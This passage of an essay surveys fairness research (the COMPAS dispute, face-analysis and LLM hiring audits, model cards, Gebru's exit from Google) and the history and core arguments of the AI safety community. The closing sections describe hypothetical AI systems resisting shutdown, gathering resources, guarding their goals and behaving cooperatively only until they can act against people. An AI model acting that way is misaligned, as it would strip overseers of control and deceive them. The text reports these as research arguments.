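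AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, also began that month, with a wider remit. In *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, its organisers listed value alignment alongside biased data and lost jobs. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors, so money from people worried about extinction supported one of the field's two main venues from the beginning.

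### The COMPAS dispute

By 2018 COMPAS was already a standard example in the field. It is a commercial tool, made by a company then called Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the algorithm's scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk", then checked court and jail records for new offences over the next two years.

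| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk rating, while the tool more often underestimated the risk of white defendants who did reoffend.

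Northpointe cited the last row in its reply. A higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups, a property called *predictive parity*, so a judge could interpret it the same way for a defendant from either group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected ProPublica's conclusion, which they attributed to faulty statistics and data analysis.

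Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sets of figures could be correct. Four quantities in any such rating system obey the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

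In a hypothetical example, the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them as high-risk. For 60% of its high-risk ratings to be right, it must also wrongly flag about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, or 20%.

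Tuning the tool can't remove this conflict. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would make the tool miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups, a high-risk rating would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. A judge would then have to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, which are essentially the exceptions Darlington had found in 1971. The equation also applies to human judges who sort people into high and low risk.

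So the gap in error rates does not by itself show that Northpointe built the software badly. Nor does predictive parity show that its use is fair, which depends partly on what a court does with the rating. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. If the extra term were 12 months, ProPublica's error rates imply that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants. But US probation officers use another tool partly to decide who needs support, and there a false positive may get somebody help they didn't need.

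*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly excluded people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the predictive values, but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica's argument relied on.

A more serious weakness on both sides is that they count people as reoffending only if police arrested them and a jail booked them, because nobody can observe every crime. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups while exaggerating the difference in their behavior, and neither side could detect this from its statistics.

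### Gender Shades and audits of face analysis

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru avoided this measurement problem in *Gender Shades* (2018) by testing software on a question with a known answer. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by gender and skin tone. They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female.

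Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but error rates differed widely by skin type and gender. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the software in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had rates of 31% and 23%. The difference suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, although a comparison of five companies can't prove it. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what police use face recognition for.

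In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported how well 189 algorithms identified faces in about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Algorithms developed in Asia showed a much smaller gap between Asian and white faces, possibly because their developers had trained them on more Asian faces. The gaps varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate algorithms had very small gaps. A month later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched shop footage to his old driving-licence photograph.

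### Audits of language models

Auditors now run similar experiments on language models, often by changing only the name on a CV. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cutoff, these differences could change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by one to three percentage points. Across 2,000 applicants, a two-point change amounts to 40 places.

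Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a different pattern when they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Models that had seemed unbiased with simpler instructions favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. Editing the internal representations of race and gender in open models usually reduced the gap to below 1%.

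Both teams used invented hiring decisions, and AI companies have since released newer models. The results are still a reason to distrust a general certificate that a model is fair, because the size of the bias, and even which group it hurts, can change with the instructions. A retailer would need to test its own prompt on its own job advertisements, and test again after the supplier updates the model.

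### Beyond the metrics

Some fairness researchers concluded that their field had defined the problem too narrowly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "abstraction traps", mistakes that come from treating fairness as a property of a model alone, apart from the people and institutions around it.

In the *framing trap*, designers leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. The retailer's model might rank men and women equally while the recruiter who reads its shortlist still prefers men. In the *portability trap*, they assume that a model that is fair in one setting will be fair in another, for example when the supplier sells a hospital a tool designed for warehouse jobs.

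Designers fall into the *formalism trap* when they expect a formula to settle what fairness means. A rejected applicant may care more about getting an explanation and an appeal than about the model's false negative rate. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new tool changes people's behaviour, as when recruiters stop trusting their own judgement. Finally, the *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that technology may not be the best answer. If warehouse staff leave because their shifts change at a day's notice, better scheduling may reduce turnover more than any screening model.

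The traps resemble the safety engineers' complaint that people test the component and neglect the system. The metrics are still useful despite the traps, because someone has to measure shortlisting rates to discover that the recruiter is undoing the model's effect.

Other researchers tried to make developers disclose more. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting datasets with sheets like those that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records who collected the data and why, whom it includes, how it was cleaned and which uses would be unsuitable. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), covering a model's intended uses and its performance for each relevant group. A card for the products in *Gender Shades* would have shown their performance for darker-skinned women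 separately.

Model cards became widely used, but developers often leave sections out. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Compulsory audits have had problems as well. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and race. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, which is the difficulty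 the paper's title refers to.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender about the large language models that companies had begun to build. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared at FAccT in 2021.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. It also argues that developers were gathering more text from the internet than anyone could document or check. Such text over-represents people with the time and safety to post online, and contains much abuse of people who lack them. The "stochastic parrot" is a language model, which the paper claims joins words according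 to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers may still assume that somebody means what the text says and trust it too much.

The claim about meaning is the most disputed. Developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct, so the description fits recent systems less well than those of 2020. The arguments about undocumented data and readers' misplaced trust don't depend on the claim about meaning.

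Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions, including learning who had reviewed it, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, said the team had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had copied confidential files.

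Whichever account of the resignation is right, the company had tried to stop its ethics researchers from signing criticism of a technology it was developing. Many fairness researchers took this as evidence that companies can't be trusted to scrutinise themselves. A year later, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to do this kind of research outside the industry.

### The case for fairness research, and whether its demands can be built

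People who give priority to this research argue that it deals with harm that has already happened to people who can be named or counted. Besides error rates, their evidence includes *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), a study of commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and used this as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 18% to 47%.

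Fairness researchers also argue that these harms fall mainly on people who can't easily refuse the system. A defendant can't ask for a different risk score, and the families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal couldn't take their claims to another tax authority. Most of the hospital patients presumably didn't know that software was ranking them. People who can afford a lawyer have a better chance of getting a person to review a decision.

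Finally, they argue that the harms come from decisions that identifiable institutions made and could make differently. One such decision was to use cost as the measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the software's developer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the measured bias fell by 84%. Microsoft likewise reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women to a few percent or less in about a year. On this view, an institution is also responsible for choosing to leave such a system unchanged.

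The case is strongest in examples like these, where the faulty choice is easy to find. Critics say many of the field's demands are much vaguer. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) use the name "Scoping Argument" for the objection that engineers asked for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in a model or its training. The history of testing partly supports the critics, since capable statisticians worked for a decade without agreeing on a definition of a fair test.

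Fairness researchers can reply that many of their demands have become requirements. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If women reached the retailer's shortlist half as often as men, the retailer would fail that check. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a safety engineering method from 1949, for companies that want to audit a model before releasing it.

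Other demands apply to the organisation that uses the model, such as giving rejected applicants reasons and someone to appeal to. Retraining the model can't meet these demands, but an engineer can still write them down and check whether the organisation meets them, just as Uber could check whether it had put a second person in each test car.

Engineering alone can't settle which of several incompatible definitions of fairness to use. Somebody has to decide whether equal error rates matter more than equal predictive value before a designer can meet either, and the answer can change with the government. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination, although the four-fifths calculation was no harder to do than before. Safety engineers also depend on society to decide how much risk is acceptable. But designers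 can't work to a demand for justice that names no decision, no affected group and no institution that should act, because nobody could tell whether they had met it.

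## How the AI safety community formed

AI safety grew out of predictions about machines that nobody had built, unlike fairness research, which began with tests and software that employers and courts were already using. For decades, those predictions led to almost no research.

### Early warnings

In a 1951 talk in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. He spent most of the talk on how a machine might learn and proposed nothing to reduce the danger.

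Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), gave a more specific reason to worry in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in once they see where it is heading, so they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. This hardly answers Wiener, who was afraid that people would put in the wrong purpose.

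In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might far surpass human intelligence. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed everyone at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first machine this capable would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He favoured building it, and wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

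These warnings probably failed to start a field because other scientists had no machine to experiment on and no theory of how one would behave. AI researchers were also falling short of their own promises, and those struggling to get a robot to stack blocks had little reason to plan for machines taking over. After a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI research.

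### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The people who took up Good's idea in the 1990s were mostly transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Many met on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, and discussed cryonics, nanotechnology and the "singularity". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had popularised that term for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Two members of the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, later did more than anyone else to turn the subject into a cause. Silva recounts that critics including Timnit Gebru trace that cause back through transhumanism to eugenics.

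In 2000, Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was 20, had taught himself instead of going to high school, and wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was morally right and do it, so its makers needn't worry about its goals. In 2001 he published a long plan for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is benevolent and stays benevolent while it rewrites its own code. Over the next couple of years he became convinced that acting on his original assumption could have killed everyone, because a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a goal that no human would endorse.

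For years the institute still hoped to build the first superhuman AI itself, but now it wanted to solve the problem of friendliness first. It raised money from technology investors such as Peter Thiel, ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and published little in academic journals. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work. Many prominent researchers say they joined the field because of his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction.

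The same circles also helped AI companies get started. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and he became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. The philosopher Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its harshest critics. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres held Yudkowsky and others who warn of doom largely responsible for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Torres also said that hardly anyone would be talking about AGI without these movements. That goes too far, since Turing and Good discussed such machines decades before the Extropians.

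### Oxford, LessWrong and effective altruism

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It studied AI alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks, and it gave university posts to people whose interests did not fit any existing department. Oxford closed the institute in 2024 after years of friction between the institute and the philosophy faculty.

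Most of the discussion took place online. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a forum that grew out of his blog posts about errors in human reasoning and the dangers of AI. *From paperclips to bombs*, an essay posted there, describes how the forum selects its contributors. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears. Members vote posts up or down, and votes from well-regarded members count for more. This keeps the standard of argument high, but it also gives the most influence to people whom existing members like. The essay reports one survey of members in which 56.5% worked in computing and 67.1% were atheists.

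Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to connect AI safety with engineering. In a 2011 conference paper on "artificial intelligence safety engineering", he argued that giving machines ethics was the wrong approach, partly because people don't agree about ethics. He wanted researchers to find ways to confine an advanced system and to prove that it would stay safe as it modified itself. Despite the name, his proposals drew more on computer security than on safety engineering methods such as fault trees and hazard analysis.

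The effective altruists had the money and recruits that the field lacked. In the late 2000s they mainly compared charities that treat or prevent disease in poor countries. Some of them then applied the same reasoning to extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. Others resisted, including Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong advising against donating to the Singularity Institute. He found its arguments about AI unconvincing and its record unimpressive.

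By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risk. He made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was advising graduates to work on the problem, and student groups were introducing it to undergraduates. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

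These origins affected which skills the community valued. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an insider's account, observes that effective altruists and LessWrong's "rationalists" tended to admire lone researchers with original ideas more than people who could build organisations and coordinate others.

### Academic and industrial standing, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which explains how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and why they would be hard to control. Elon Musk recommended it within weeks, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) notes that the book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. It brought together an argument that had been spread across scattered papers and hundreds of blog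 posts, so people could now cite or attack a single book. Many machine-learning researchers criticized it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In January 2015, a month after the first workshop on fairness in machine learning, the new Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people like Bostrom. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls it "a landmark event". Afterwards the institute published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and didn't mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Hassabis and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. An accompanying list of research topics ranged from unemployment and the legal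 liability of self-driving cars to the control of superhuman machines.

The letter was broad enough that an expert in checking software for errors could sign it without believing anything about superintelligence. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many researchers feared extinction, although the letter did make the subject respectable.

Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. These were the first substantial grants open to academics with no ties to Yudkowsky or Bostrom. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

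In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit, with $1 billion in pledges. It gave safety researchers jobs alongside the people building the most capable systems, but also gave DeepMind a well-funded rival. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed problems that could be studied in ordinary machine-learning systems.

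Two months later, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Students could now do a doctorate in AI safety under a scientist whom computer science departments could not easily dismiss as an outsider.

Wider acceptance took longer. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* still described AI safety as a nascent community without an independent conference, although the big machine-learning meetings by then regularly included workshops on it.

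### Ahmed and colleagues on the community's "epistemic culture"

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community from outside in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). Ahmed had noticed a tightly knit group with these interests as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix that the project began in 2022 because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was about to make the group much richer. She presented early results at CITP, the technology policy centre at Princeton where the team worked.

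The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used the term *epistemic culture* for the practices a group of specialists uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues conducted a qualitative study of how people in AI safety develop and maintain their epistemic culture. They examined four sites: web forums together with career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography.

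One account begins with an imagined undergraduate who wants to study the ethics of computing. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums and decides to devote her career to reducing the risks of AI. She ends up at a technology company, building large language models and reading safety papers from the forums in her spare time.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is a few years away could give a student a reason to change careers. She would then write for readers who already accept the forecast, and her papers would help persuade the next student. Prizes for challenging such forecasts can in principle counter this. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates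 about AI, though the fund itself would largely decide whether an argument had succeeded.

The study concludes that the community has fused its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate those claims. Members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will keep influencing public debate whatever happens to any one institution.

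Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or particle physics. Explaining how people came to believe something also doesn't show that they are wrong. But Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's links to effective altruism. This is more damaging, because readers of a policy paper can't allow for its authors' commitments if they don't know about them.

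The community barely responded at first. A LessWrong post of the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments. None discussed the findings, and two complained that the text was hard to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* takes the study more seriously but points out that it set no minimum standards for research. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a code that would require researchers to publish the materials behind their results and document how they tested them, so that outsiders could check the claims of even a very close-knit group.

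### Growth since 2022

In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. His philanthropic fund collapsed with it, less than a year after it opened, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a term off from teaching to do research, and according to Ahmed they thought of it as an ordinary grant. The scandal embarrassed effective altruists and left many projects without promised money. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and interest in the dangers of AI soon spread far beyond the people Bankman-Fried had funded.

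The field had about 1,100 full-time workers, according to the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. A curve fitted to the technical figures rises by 21% a year, which would double the number of researchers roughly every three and a half years.

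These numbers are rough. The author looked at organisations' websites, staff profiles and publications, then guessed how many people worked on safety. Someone at Russell's centre replied that it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge centre, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The rise from 400 to 1,100 exaggerates the growth, because the later count included more organisations.

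The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. The non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which do much of their work on present-day harms. A count limited to the narrow sense of the term would exclude most of that work.

Other figures suggest the growth is real. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended the event that December.

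Many members of the community now work for AI companies or governments. The 2025 count lists 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, more than at any other organisation, although it probably undercounts staff at the companies. People also move between organisations. Paul Christiano, for example, worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began as a project. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

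Safety researchers who work at AI companies have some influence over them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that safety researchers have persuaded companies to devote significant computing power to alignment. It also reports the worry that companies use such work for "safetywashing", pointing to their safety research while they continue to build more powerful models at full speed.

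### The costs of insularity

Some of the sharpest criticism of the community comes from its own members. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more disagreement than the interviewer expected, including about whether the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Asked about the community's mistakes, the experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

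Insularity can slow research. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, because even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Conference reviewers might have caught some of this duplication, though Transformer also reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly delegate reviews to ChatGPT.

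A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that the company's lawyers and communications staff closely reviewed draft papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about image rather than rigour. If this single account is typical of AI companies, people with a commercial interest in the results filter the companies' research on the dangers of AI before it reaches the public.

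An April 2026 article in Transformer argues that the AI safety community has been too insular politically, relying for years on private meetings with executives and officials and leaving public opinion to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. In a poll the previous year, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, wants the community to ally itself with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children, because technical arguments alone can't match the industry's money.

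The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks a coalition for everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk, and that a badly run popular movement could squander the community's reputation for expertise. The protest and the poll show that the quiet approach hasn't won mass support, but not that a law backed by people angry about data centres would help prevent a loss of control over AI.

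*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds, however, that AI safety research has broadened in response to its critics and now includes governance and system safety from engineering. Even Yudkowsky, who for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction, has turned to public outreach. In February 2026 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in Berkeley.

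## What AI safety researchers study, and why they give it priority

People in the AI safety community disagree about a good deal, but most of them give similar reasons for working on systems that don't exist yet:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities at nearly every kind of intellectual work.
2. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, because both help it reach the goal.
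3. Nobody knows how to specify a complicated goal completely, or how to check which goal a trained system has.
4. If such a system escaped control, people might get no chance to learn from the failure.
5. Few people work on the problem, so each extra person can make a large difference.

This argument requires only a fair chance that AI will surpass people. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together two groups with very different expectations. Three of the co-authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The other two expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

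AI safety differs most from safety engineering in how far it can rely on learning from failure. The Therac-25, Piper Alpha and the Tempe crash all killed people, but investigators could find out why and engineers could change the next design. If an AI system permanently took control from people, nobody could investigate the failure or change the next design. This argument is weaker if a smaller failure is likely to come first and serve as a warning. The argument that the field is neglected also weakens as the field grows beyond the roughly 1,100 people who worked in it in 2025.

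### Why very different goals could lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. With this *orthogonality thesis*, he rejects Yudkowsky's early assumption that intelligence brings good goals with it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not which goals developers will actually produce.

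His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The pi machine could calculate more digits with more computers, and would calculate fewer if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. So it has reasons to gain resources, stay running and protect its goal, even though nobody gave it these aims.

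A modest goal may not remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. If checking had no downside for it and it had no better option, it might never stop.

Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced systems would have such tendencies unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do so.

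He adds qualifications that popular versions tend to omit. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort, or rivals may already hold them. An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it. But the pi machine might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, then act against them once it expected to produce more without them, so its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence about its goal.

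In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and keep its options open, but would have no general tendency to preserve itself or acquire resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. Real systems, however, don't have random desires. Developers train them to finish long tasks, which makes time and computing power useful to them. A proof about all possible minds therefore can't settle how far the thesis applies to real systems, because that depends on their training.

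### The expected-value step

To get from "this could happen" to "work on this first", many people in the community multiply the size of the harm by its probability. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 5%, which is also the median answer AI researchers gave in two surveys when asked about an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Suppose too that a $1 billion research programme would lower the chance to 4.99%. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme would save

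0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives

in expectation, at $1,250 each. The best charities working on malaria and similar diseases save a life for a few thousand dollars.

If the programme were only a tenth as effective, saving a life would cost $12,500, and the charities would do it for less. *Longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, can change this result. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, even the weaker programme would save a life for about $99.

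So the argument needs longtermism only when the risk is small, hard to reduce or distant. An extinction 150 years from now would kill nobody alive today. But a 5% chance of extinction within ten years is about 0.5% a year for each person, roughly forty times an American's annual chance of dying on the roads. Someone who cared only about their own family could want governments to act on that. The inputs are still guesses, and critics doubt that such guesses should guide policy.

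### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

None of this gave machine-learning researchers specific problems to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to provide some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, then at Google, now runs the AI company Anthropic. The group thought that talk of superintelligence led to imprecise speculation, and that researchers could study the underlying difficulties in existing systems.

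"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. A safety engineer would call that behaviour a hazard and keep "accident" for the loss it causes. The paper sorted the causes into a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to check often, and a learning process that goes wrong even though the objective is right. From these it derived five problems, which it illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

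**Negative side effects.** A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in the way. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it might damage. If they penalise any change from the room's starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing the room. They could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy.

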